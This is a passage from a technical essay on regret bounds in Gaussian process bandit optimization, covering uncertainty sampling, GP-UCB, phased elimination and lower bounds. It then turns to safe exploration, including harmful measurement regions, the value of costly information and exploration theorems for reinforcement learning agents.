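After the last reading, the learner recommends the location x̂ with the highest posterior mean. Suppose the confidence intervals hold at x* and at x̂, with multiplier β^(1/2). Then

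f(x*) ≤ μ_T(x*) + β^(1/2) σ_T(x*)

f(x̂) ≥ μ_T(x̂) − β^(1/2) σ_T(x̂).

Subtract the second line from the first. Since μ_T(x̂) is at least μ_T(x*), the means can only reduce the difference, which leaves

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ β^(1/2) (σ_T(x*) + σ_T(x̂)) ≤ 2β^(1/2) max σ_T.

The learner needs low uncertainty at only two locations, but it can't tell beforehand which two, so it reduces the uncertainty everywhere. Inserting the main variance bound gives

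f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ 2β^(1/2) √(2γ_T / (T log(1 + 1/λ²))).

Uncertainty sampling picks locations without using the readings, so the narrow interval applies and β^(1/2) grows only like √(log T). The simple regret is therefore of order √(γ_T/T), up to logarithms. Vakili and colleagues proved this for every fixed function of norm at most B. Their version is slightly sharper because x* is unknown but fixed, so the interval at x* has to hold at only that one location. The interval at x̂ has to hold across the whole grid, since x̂ depends on the readings.

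After 10,000 readings in the ring corridor, σ_T was 0.028 degrees. The multiplier is 7.7 at x* and 10.1 at x̂, so with 95% probability the recommended place is at most 0.50 degrees cooler than the warmest one. With 100 readings, the bound is 2.7 degrees.

### No method can do much better

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved limits that apply to every method. Their proof divides the domain into cells of width w and gives each cell a function that peaks there at height 2ε and stays below ε in all the other cells. No location is therefore within ε of the best value for more than one of these functions, so a learner with simple regret below ε must work out which cell contains the peak. Detecting a peak of that height takes about R²/ε² readings near it, where R is the noise scale, and the learner may have to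 search most of the cells.

The norm bound B limits how narrow the peaks can be. For a Matérn kernel, w can be as small as about (ε/B)^(1/ν), so the number of measurements needed is at least of order

(R²/ε²) (B/ε)^(d/ν).

For fixed B and R, uncertainty sampling needs (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) measurements times a power of log(1/ε), and no other method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

The comparison is less conclusive for the squared exponential kernel. Under this kernel, a function that is nonzero only inside one cell has infinite norm, so Scarlett and colleagues use peaks with small ripples that extend across the domain. Their lower bound is of order (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(d/2), while the upper bound of Vakili and colleagues is (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(d+2). These differ only in the power of the logarithm, but that difference grows with the dimension. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.01, the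 two expressions differ by a factor of about 44,000.

### The bound it replaced

Earlier analyses gave a simple regret bound of order γ_T/√T, which is √γ_T times the new bound. For a Matérn kernel, the older bound scales as T^((d−2ν)/(4ν+2d)), the same rate as the width of the adaptive interval, so it doesn't shrink as T grows when d ≥ 2ν. The new bound shrinks in any number of dimensions. For ν = 5/2, the table shows the factor by which T must increase to halve each bound, ignoring logarithms.

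| Dimensions | Older bound, γ_T/√T | Newer bound, √(γ_T/T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 256 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 262,144 | 12 |
| 5 | never halves | 16 |
| 10 | never halves | 64 |

In 2017 the older bound was useful in even fewer cases, because the best known growth rate for γ_T was looser. It required 2ν to exceed d(d+1), which for ν = 5/2 holds only in one dimension. Scarlett and colleagues suspected that the bounds were too loose, because they thought the average regret per measurement should be able to shrink to zero for every ν and d.

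### What the experiments can support

These bounds concern the worst function of norm at most B, which may be unlike functions met in practice. Vakili and colleagues also compared uncertainty sampling with three rules that favour locations with high predicted values (GP-UCB, probability of improvement and expected improvement). They generated test functions on [0, 1] using the learner's kernel, either squared exponential or Matérn with ν = 5/2, with a lengthscale of 0.2. They added Gaussian or Laplace noise and averaged the simple regret over 25 runs. They also compared the rules on two standard benchmark functions.

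They caution that neither their theory nor their experiments prove that uncertainty sampling is better in practice. But they give two reasons why rules like GP-UCB may have higher simple regret. Such rules can take too many measurements around a local maximum, and they depend on a parameter that users often set too conservatively in order to satisfy a theorem. However, an interval only five lengthscales long is an easy case for uncertainty sampling, because a few measurements cover it.

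### Why the cumulative regret grows in proportion to T

Uncertainty sampling keeps measuring the cold rooms even after it is clear that they are cold. A short argument shows that any rule that ignores the readings incurs high regret this way.

The functions f and −f have the same norm, and the learner measures the same locations for both. At step t, the regret is max f − f(x_t) under f and f(x_t) − min f under −f. These add up to max f − min f, whatever x_t is. Over T steps, the two cumulative regrets therefore add up to T(max f − min f), so at least one of them is at least T(max f − min f)/2.

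Suppose the temperature rises and falls once around the ring corridor, reaching 5 degrees above and 5 degrees below its average. Evenly spread readings are on average 5 degrees below the maximum. After 10,000 readings the cumulative regret is 50,000 degrees, although the temperature at the final recommended location is within half a degree of the maximum.

An obvious remedy is to use uncertainty sampling for n steps and then stay at the recommended location for the remaining T − n. The regret from the first phase is proportional to n, and for a Matérn kernel the regret from the second is about T · n^(−ν/(2ν+d)). Balancing the two gives a cumulative regret of order T^((2ν+d)/(3ν+d)), up to logarithms. With ν = 5/2 in two dimensions, that is T^0.74, so the average regret per measurement now shrinks as T grows, but there are better ways to use the measurements.

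### Adding the predicted value to the uncertainty

GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound, was the algorithm at the centre of Srinivas and colleagues' 2009 paper. At each step the learner measures where

μ_(t−1)(x) + β^(1/2) σ_(t−1)(x)

is greatest. This is the upper end of the confidence interval, so a location qualifies either because the model predicts a high value there or because the model knows little about it.

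The three rooms in a row show how GP-UCB differs from uncertainty sampling. Suppose the learner has measured both end rooms and found the left one 1 degree above the prior mean and the right one 1 degree below. The left room now has a posterior mean of +0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the middle room has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.64. Uncertainty sampling measures the middle room next. With a multiplier of 2, the GP-UCB scores are 1.50 for the left room and 1.29 for the middle, so GP-UCB measures the left room again. With a multiplier of 3, the scores are 1.80 and 1.93, so it measures the middle room. GP-UCB behaves more like uncertainty sampling as the multiplier increases.

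If the intervals hold, f(x*) is at most the score at x*, which is at most the score at the measured location x_t. The true value at x_t is at least μ_(t−1)(x_t) − β^(1/2) σ_(t−1)(x_t). The regret of the step is therefore at most

2β^(1/2) σ_(t−1)(x_t).

A measurement can have high regret only where the uncertainty is high, and measuring there reduces that uncertainty. The cumulative regret is therefore at most of order β^(1/2) √(Tγ_T), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the bound on the sum of the variances at the measured points.

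GP-UCB uses the readings to choose locations, so for a fixed function it needs the wider interval, whose multiplier β^(1/2) grows like √γ_T. This makes the cumulative regret bound γ_T√T, and dividing by T gives the older bound on simple regret. Wang and Zhang (2023) report in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* that the best known bound for a Matérn kernel comes from Whitehouse and others, who let the model's assumed noise variance λ² grow with the number of measurements and obtained a cumulative regret of order T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)), up to logarithms.

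### Discarding places that cannot be best

Phased elimination keeps uncertainty sampling but applies it in rounds, to a shrinking set of candidates.

1. Run uncertainty sampling for N steps on the locations that are still candidates.
2. Using only this round's readings, compute a confidence interval at every candidate.
3. Discard each candidate whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit of any candidate.
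4. Start a new round, for example with 2N steps.

The set of candidates depends on earlier readings, but the locations within a round don't depend on that round's noise, so the narrow interval is valid. The drawback is that each round's intervals ignore all earlier data.

As long as the intervals contain the true values of f, the learner never discards x*, because the upper limit at x* is at least f(x*) and no lower limit exceeds f(x*). Any other remaining point has an upper limit at least as high as the lower limit at x*, so its value is within 4β^(1/2) max σ_N of the best. This bounds the regret of each measurement in the next round, and it is of order √(γ_N/N), up to logarithmic factors. The next round has 2N steps, so it adds regret of order √(Nγ_N). Because the rounds double in length, the last few contribute most of the regret, and the cumulative regret is of order √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic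 factors.

In the ring corridor, a first round of 100 readings gives intervals of about ±1.5 degrees. If the posterior mean is accurate, the learner discards every place more than 3 degrees below the maximum. For the single wave of 5 degrees, that leaves 37% of the corridor for the next round.

The table gives the exponent a in each method's upper bound on cumulative regret, which is of order T^a up to logarithmic factors, under a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2.

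| Method | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty sampling, then a single switch | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GP-UCB, bound of order γ_T√T | 0.79 | no useful bound |
| GP-UCB, λ² growing with T | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Phased elimination | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Lower bound for any method | 0.64 | 0.83 |

In ten dimensions, even the crude plan with a single switch has a better guarantee than GP-UCB.

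Scarlett and colleagues proved the lower bound in the last row, T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), with the same needle argument. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) extends it to every continuous, non-constant kernel. For any compact domain and any method, some function of norm at most B gives that method an expected cumulative regret at least of order √(Tγ_T/log T).

Roughly, if T readings can determine D separate patterns, the learner can take only about T/D readings of each. A peak of height R√(D/T) is then too small to detect reliably, and missing it T times gives a regret of about R√(TD). D is a version of the effective dimension, and γ_T exceeds it by at most a factor of order log T.

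Ma and Scarlett show that this logarithm can't always be removed. With only three rooms, for instance, γ_T grows like log T, but the best possible cumulative regret grows like √T. For Matérn kernels with ν below 2, they show that the exact rate is √(Tγ_T), up to a constant factor. For the squared exponential kernel, combining their result with the growth rate from Janz and colleagues gives a lower bound on cumulative regret of order √(T (log T/log log T)^d). This narrows the gap to the upper bound to a few logarithmic factors in any number of dimensions.

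### Regret without noise

When measurements are exact, the confidence multiplier is B no matter how the learner chose its locations, so there is no longer a penalty for choosing them based on earlier readings. Two results from 2025 show how much this helps.

The simple regret of uncertainty sampling is at most 2B times the worst-case uncertainty. Iwazaki and Takeno proved noise-free rates for that uncertainty under both kernels, so the simple regret shrinks at those rates too. The Matérn rate, T^(−ν/d) up to logarithms, matches a lower bound that Bull proved in 2011. The cumulative regret still grows in proportion to T without noise, because the mirror-image argument does not depend on noise.

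For phased elimination, Iwazaki and Takeno proved much smaller cumulative regret than in the noisy case. Iwazaki (2025), in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret*, then showed that plain GP-UCB does at least as well:

| Kernel | Phased elimination | GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | log T | constant |
| Matérn, ν > d | log T | constant |
| Matérn, ν = d | slightly above (log T)² | (log T)² |
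| Matérn, ν < d | T^((d−ν)/d), up to logarithms | T^((d−ν)/d), up to logarithms |

A constant means the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues. By the argument for GP-UCB above, the total is at most 2B times the sum of the standard deviations at the measured locations, each taken just before the measurement. Iwazaki proved that this sum is bounded for every sequence of locations when the kernel is squared exponential, or Matérn with ν > d. The result is plausible because the standard deviations fall roughly like t^(−ν/d), which has a finite sum over t when ν > d.

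Iwazaki also compared the algorithms in two dimensions, averaging over 3,000 runs. GP-UCB had lower cumulative regret than both phased elimination and another nearly optimal method, which samples at random. Earlier studies found the same pattern with noisy measurements, where GP-UCB has the weaker guarantee.

### When results arrive late

A laboratory may run many experiments at once, so the learner has to choose new locations while earlier results are still pending. These delays don't affect uncertainty sampling, because the learner can plan every location in advance. They do hurt rules that use the readings. Previous regret bounds for those rules either grew by a factor that depends on the number of pending results, Q, or required an opening phase of uncertainty sampling, which often performs poorly in practice.

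Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, removed the need for it. They analyse Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a random function from the posterior and measures where that function is highest. The randomness spreads out the pending measurements. In their bound, Q appears in a separate added term instead of multiplying the whole bound.

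Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound is about 7,200 and the new one about 2,000 for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 in two dimensions, with 100 pending results and 10,000 measurements. As the number of measurements T grows, the regret caused by the delay becomes negligible relative to the rest. Takeno and Iwazaki note that their bounds aren't tight, since phased elimination has a better guarantee in this setting too. They study Thompson sampling because people use it in practice.

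### Reducing uncertainty where the best point may be

The derivation of the simple-regret bound suggests another approach, which is to reduce the uncertainty at x* and ignore most other places. *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno, 2026) studies a rule of this kind. The learner draws several functions from the posterior and finds the highest point of each, giving a sample of places where x* might be. For every possible next measurement, it then calculates the average standard deviation that would remain at those places, and it picks the measurement with the smallest average.

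As in the three-room example, choosing the best single step each time does not always lead to the best set of measurements. Diminishing returns would limit the loss, but the posterior variance does not always have this property.

Takeno therefore adds a bonus for measuring uncertain locations, which brings the rule closer to uncertainty sampling. He proves that the modified rule's expected simple regret goes to zero when f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed function of norm at most B.

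### Is the gap for GP-UCB closed?

The gap is closed up to logarithmic factors for noise-free measurements, and largely closed for functions drawn from the Gaussian process. For such functions, Iwazaki proved in another 2025 paper that GP-UCB has a cumulative regret of about √T with the squared exponential kernel and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. The proof uses the fact that the measurements concentrate as the algorithm runs, so they provide less information than the maximum, γ_T.

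For a fixed function and noisy readings, the gap remains open, and part of it probably comes from the algorithm rather than the proofs. Wang and Zhang proved a lower bound for GP-UCB under Matérn kernels. Their example has one true peak and many other places where a peak of the same size could be. With a large multiplier, GP-UCB keeps sampling the places without a peak long after it could have stopped. If the product λ²β grows like a power of T, the regret exceeds the best possible rate by a power of T.

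Wang and Zhang's formula covers the settings Whitehouse and others used to prove the best known upper bound. For those settings it gives T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)), the same exponent as the upper bound, so a better proof could improve the bound by at most logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the intervals hold everywhere with some margin, as the usual proofs require. A learner that used a much smaller multiplier might still do better, but nobody has proved it.

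Hu and Simchi-Levi conclude from their result on adaptive intervals that narrower intervals valid for every kernel and every way of choosing locations can't close the gap, because such intervals don't exist. Special properties of Matérn kernels or of GP-UCB might still allow the gap to be closed. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) constructs an example in which two ways of setting GP-UCB's parameters lead to regret proportional to T, although other methods do better. It leaves open whether the same can happen with a Matérn kernel.

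A modified GP-UCB reaches the best rates. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, use data thinning to make two copies of each reading. The learner uses one copy to choose locations by GP-UCB and the other, for which the narrow interval is valid, to make its recommendation.

They also double the multiplier in the GP-UCB score, so the measured location always has at least a third of the largest standard deviation among the places that could still be best. Let x̄ be the most uncertain of those places. Since x̄ could still be best, the difference μ(x_t) − μ(x̄) is at most β^(1/2)(σ(x_t) + σ(x̄)). Since x_t has the highest score, the same difference is at least 2β^(1/2)(σ(x̄) − σ(x_t)). Together these give σ(x̄) ≤ 3σ(x_t). The proof for uncertainty sampling therefore applies to the places that could still be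 best, with an extra factor of 3.

This gives a simple regret of order √(γ_T/T), up to logarithmic factors. Takeno and colleagues have to add phased elimination to get a cumulative regret of order √(Tγ_T). Both results require Gaussian noise with a known variance. Each copy has twice the noise variance, which under a Matérn kernel weakens the uncertainty guarantee about as much as halving the number of measurements.

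Their experiments use a three-dimensional grid of 4,096 locations and 32 runs. On functions generated from the kernel, GP-UCB, GP-UCB with data thinning, and uncertainty sampling had similar simple regret because the theory requires such a large multiplier. In a second test, the prior mean gave the function's rough shape, a hill with a flat top in the middle of the domain. There the GP-UCB variants beat both uncertainty sampling and phased elimination, which took measurements on the slopes, where the prior mean already made a maximum very unlikely.

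## Why the strategy fails when a measurement can do harm

The bounds so far assume that the learner may measure anywhere, and that the worst a bad measurement can do is miss a gain. In many experiments neither is true. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes physicians who choose stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted along the spines of injured patients. Some patterns help recovery and others hurt, and nobody knows beforehand which. A learner that used uncertainty sampling here would eventually try the painful patterns too.

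1. The rule chooses the location with the greatest posterior variance and considers nothing else.
2. The posterior variance does not depend on the observed values. A painful response and an excellent one at the same setting lead to the same next measurement.
3. Under this rule, the variance goes to zero everywhere in the domain.
4. The variance at a location cannot go to zero unless the learner measures arbitrarily close to it.

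The learner therefore enters every region, however small, and a bad result there doesn't stop it from coming back. Only the fourth premise depends on the kernel.

Re-estimating the lengthscale ℓ from the readings would make the variance depend on them, but this would hardly help. Changing ℓ changes the variance across the whole domain, so a harmful reading wouldn't specifically steer the learner away from nearby points.

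### A harmful interval on a line

Suppose a machine has one setting between 0 and 1, and settings in an unknown interval of width 0.05 are harmful. The readings are exact, and the kernel is Matérn with ν = 1/2. With this kernel, the variance between two neighbouring measurements depends only on the gap between them and is greatest at the midpoint. A learner that starts at 0 therefore measures at 1, then at 0.5, and then keeps halving the widest gap.

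After 17 measurements the points are 0.0625 apart, and a randomly placed harmful interval has about a one in five chance of containing none of them. After 33 measurements the points are 0.031 apart, so at least one is in the interval wherever it lies. An evenly spaced design would need 21 measurements to guarantee this. After 1,025 measurements, about 51 have been harmful, in proportion to the interval's share of the domain.

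Harm can also come much sooner. Uncertainty sampling tends to visit the edges of the domain first, and for a dose or a motor speed, one edge is the most extreme setting. If the harmful interval runs from 0.95 to 1, the learner in this example takes its second measurement inside it.

In higher dimensions, a small region can go unmeasured for longer. A grid needs 441 points to guarantee hitting a square with sides of 0.05, and more than ten trillion to guarantee hitting a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length. But a harmful region that fills 5% of the volume will still receive roughly 5% of the measurements once they have spread out.

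### Can the learner leave a gap?

Vazquez and Bect (2007) named the fourth premise the no-empty-ball property in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*. A kernel has this property if the variance at a location goes to zero only when measurements come arbitrarily close to that location. The converse holds for every continuous kernel, because an exact measurement close enough to a location leaves little variance there.

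They proved that a kernel has the property if its spectral density, the strength of each frequency, falls no faster than some power of the frequency. All Matérn kernels meet this condition. The condition is enough because, as in the noise-free lower bound, exact readings can't rule out a function that is nonzero only inside the gap.

Their theorem concerns exact readings. For noisy ones, a standard formula for the posterior variance gives a count of the measurements needed:

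σ²_T(x) = max over g of g(x)² / (‖g‖² + Σ g(x_i)²/λ²).

Any function g therefore gives a lower limit on the variance. For the harmful interval above, let g be a triangular peak that rises to 1 in the middle of the interval and is zero outside it. With ν = 1/2 and a lengthscale of 0.2, its squared norm is about 8. Only measurements inside the interval add to the sum, and each adds at most 1/λ², so with n of them the variance in the middle is at least 1/(8 + n/λ²).

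With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, reducing the posterior standard deviation in the harmful interval to 0.1 takes at least 23 measurements there, and reducing it to 0.05 takes at least 98. The problem is the goal of low uncertainty everywhere, because these minimums apply to every rule for choosing points.

Rules that take the observed values into account can also make harmful measurements. Expected improvement measures where the expected gain over the best value so far is largest. Vazquez and Bect proved that with exact readings and a no-empty-ball kernel, it too measures arbitrarily close to every location, for every function of finite norm. Sui and colleagues make a similar complaint about GP-UCB, which does not restrict where the learner may measure. They add that methods for finding the boundary where a function crosses a threshold generally sample on both sides of that boundary.

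The squared exponential kernel is the exception because it lacks the no-empty-ball property, as Vazquez and Bect (2009) proved in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*. Functions of finite norm under this kernel are so smooth that exact readings filling any small region determine them across the whole domain, and the variance goes to zero even far from all the data. Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2019), in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, later proved, without assuming the no-empty-ball property, that expected improvement finds the maximum of almost every function drawn from the model. They note that the property "excludes very regular Gaussian processes".

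Noise makes measurements taken outside a harmful region nearly useless for learning what happens more than a short distance inside it, although in principle they could be enough. To extrapolate, the learner has to combine readings with large weights of alternating sign, which magnify the errors. For example, if a learner fits a polynomial through ten equally spaced readings and extends it by one more step, the error in the extrapolated value has a standard deviation 430 times that of the noise in a single reading. The Gaussian process avoids such large weights, but as a result the noise-free error in the decomposition by Vakili and colleagues stays large.

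Suppose a learner takes a million readings on a line, all more than three lengthscales from x, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. If g is a smooth bump with three-quarters of the kernel's lengthscale, the variance formula gives a posterior standard deviation at x of at least 0.70.

In a narrow gap between measurements, however, the uncertainty depends strongly on the kernel. If the learner has exact readings at both ends of the harmful interval and the lengthscale is 0.2, the standard deviation in the middle is 0.35 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, but only 0.011 under the squared exponential. Under the smoother kernel, uncertainty sampling may well leave an interval this narrow unmeasured for a long time. That would be luck, because the choice of where to measure doesn't depend on where the harm is.

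### A running cost, a forbidden threshold and a broken machine

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Some harm adds up, such as mild discomfort at each trial. Sometimes there is a safety threshold, as in Sui and colleagues' definition, which requires f(x_t) to be at least h at every step. Other harm ends the experiment, as when a robot breaks.

Cumulative regret is a reasonable way to track harm that adds up across measurements. Simple regret leaves this harm out, even when a patient has to undergo every measurement.

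Neither measure includes the threshold h, so neither shows whether a learner crossed it. Suppose the best value is 10 and any value below 0 is harmful. A cautious learner measures 1,000 times at a setting with value 5 and recommends that setting. A bold learner measures once at a setting with value −20 and 999 times at the best setting, which it recommends.

| Learner | Cumulative regret | Simple regret | Harmful measurements |
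|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Bold | 30 | 0 | 1 |

The bold learner did much better by both measures of regret. It may indeed be the better learner if the value of −20 represents a passing discomfort, but the regret figures are irrelevant if that value represents an injury the physician had promised to avoid.

Damage that ends the experiment is a more basic problem, because a bound for T measurements applies only if the learner can take all T. Suppose the machine from the earlier example breaks as soon as the learner enters the harmful interval, which happens by the 33rd measurement. With a lengthscale of 0.2, the worst-case standard deviation is then at least 0.28, and it stays there. By the noise-free theory, it would have dropped to 0.05 after 1,025 measurements. The theory is correct, but the machine breaks before the learner can take that many, and it would still do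 so if the rate of convergence were faster.

One could instead count the broken machine's full shortfall as regret at every remaining step. Cumulative regret would then grow in proportion to T whatever the learner did afterwards. Simple regret would still depend only on the recommendation, and a learner might recommend a good setting for the machine even after breaking it.

### Good's theorem and evidence that isn't free

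Gathering information can be a mistake, which may seem odd given a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. The theorem proves that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

The proof is short. Suppose an observation has several possible outcomes k, with probabilities P(k), and let U(a, k) be the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen outcome k. An agent who observes first can choose the best act for each outcome, while one who doesn't observe has to choose a single act for all of them. Hence

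Σ P(k) · max over a of U(a, k) ≥ max over a of Σ P(k) · U(a, k).

The left side is larger whenever the observation could change the choice in a way that matters. At worst, the agent acts as if it had seen nothing. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) uses this to explain the classical result that information can't have negative value for an agent who can ignore it.

Ignoring a reading doesn't undo the measurement that produced it. Torsell reports that Good himself added the condition "provided that the cost is negligible". Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, give two requirements. The observation must have no cost, including time and lost opportunities, and making it must not affect anything on which the success of the available acts depends. A painful test violates the first requirement, and a test that breaks the machine violates both because it also changes what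 the machine can do afterwards. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists an independence condition like the second requirement among the theorem's conditions and credits Seidenfeld with showing in 2009 that the theorem can fail without it.

The most informative measurement can be the worst choice. For example, a workshop can keep its machine at the present speed, which is worth 0 (in thousands of dollars), or run it faster. With probability 1/2, the machine can withstand the higher speed, which would be worth 10. Otherwise it breaks, and replacing it costs 30. Without further evidence, switching has an expected value of 5 − 15 = −10, so the workshop should keep the present speed.

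It could first test the machine at the higher speed, which shows for certain whether the machine can stand it. Or it could test an intermediate speed, which has a 2% chance of breaking the machine and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the machine can stand the higher speed.

If the tests did no damage, the full test would be worth 5, because half the time the workshop would switch and gain 10. The intermediate test would be worth 3, because half the time it gives a good sign, after which switching has an expected value of 9 − 3 = 6. When the damage is counted, the intermediate test is worth more than the full test.

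| Test | Value if the test is free | Expected damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate speed | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Higher speed | 5 | 15 | −10 |

A learner that only maximizes information runs the full test, which has the same expected value as switching blindly because testing the higher speed means using it once. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) calls the quantity in the last column the net value of information. It describes a simple procedure that compares the expected utility of each observation, including its cost, with that of acting immediately. The agent stops observing if no observation is worth its cost, whereas uncertainty sampling has no such stopping point.

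Whether a harmful measurement is worth making also depends on how often its result can be used. If the workshop had ten identical machines, testing one of them at full speed would be worth 50 − 15 = 35, and the test would be worthwhile with more than three machines. This reasoning works for costs that add up. Someone who treats the threshold as absolute would refuse the test for any number of machines, and if the damage ends the whole enterprise, there are no later machines to benefit.

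### Agents that have to try everything

A similar argument applies to agents whose actions change their situation. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position.

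Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

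The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. Suppose the agent stops trying one of them. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen, but one more try there would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it falls far short of the optimum in that environment and isn't asymptotically optimal. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

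Like the triangular peak in the harmful interval, the imagined environment is a possibility that the data leave open. A guarantee that covers every such possibility requires the learner to check each one.

The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't already offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent in that position could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that their conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

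Asymptotic optimality doesn't measure the loss, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in a trap where no action makes any difference therefore counts as optimal. Cumulative regret is a stricter standard because it compares the agent with what was possible from the start. But Cohen and colleagues note that it was already well known that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps fall into traps where they exist.

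The theorem's main limit is that it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A learner with stronger prior beliefs can decide that some things aren't worth trying. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 forever after. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to this change never happening. The uncertain action is worth trying at the start. But if it still gives nothing at step 100, that probability rises to 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, even though the agent may miss a large reward forever.

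They propose an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, which is safe only if the mentor is safe. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less.

### Being able to go back

Most guarantees for exploration in reinforcement learning assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because after a crash it can't fly back to its starting point. The theorems about uncertainty sampling rely on a simple version of the same assumption, that the learner can still measure anywhere after each measurement.

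Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the agent explore only in ways it can recover from. A plan is safe at level δ if, given the agent's current beliefs, the agent could return home with probability at least δ when recalled at a random time. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every plan that meets this condition is safe at level δ, but the condition may rule out some other safe plans.

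Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires one return plan that works with probability δ across all the possibilities the agent considers. Requiring only that a return route exist would be too weak. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of two paths leads home, but not which, and a wrong choice is final. A return route certainly exists, but the agent has only an even chance of taking it.

The method was tested in a simulation of a rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

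| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Even the strictest requirement more than doubled what it learned, though it learned more when the required probability of safety was lower. When Moldovan and Abbeel had the rover plan with its average beliefs and ignore its uncertainty, it did as badly as with no requirement. These results come from one stretch of terrain, and a rover on flat ground would have gained nothing from the requirement.

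*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this idea with a safety threshold. Its agent starts from a few states known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to judge whether neighbouring states are safe before it visits them, while keeping a way back. Sui and colleagues consider a simpler problem in which a measurement doesn't move the learner, so it doesn't need to plan a way back. This lets them prove more than Moldovan and Abbeel, whose method isn't guaranteed to converge and who face some environments where no safe plan exists.

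## Measuring only points certified as safe

The natural remedy is to restrict the points the rule can choose from. At each step, the learner works out which points are safe enough to measure, then measures the one with the greatest posterior variance. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) expresses this as maximising σ_T(x) over all points x whose probability of being unsafe, given the readings so far, is at most a small number α.

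The readings now affect where the learner measures, because they determine which points count as safe. A bad reading lowers the predicted safety of neighbouring points, so the learner tends to avoid them. But it can no longer plan all its measurements in advance. For a fixed function, it also can't use the narrow confidence interval, which is valid only if the measurement locations don't depend on the errors.

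### A second model for safety

Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) designed the method in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* with combustion engines and gas turbines in mind. It uses two Gaussian processes. One models f, the quantity to be learned, and the other models g, a function that is positive where the system is safe and negative where it isn't.

Schillinger, who developed the method further in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Siegen, compares g to the system's health. If an engine has a temperature limit, g is close to 1 when the engine is cool, slightly above 0 just below the limit, and negative beyond it. The next measurement is then at the point that maximises

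σ_f(x), subject to μ_g(x) − ν σ_g(x) ≥ 0,

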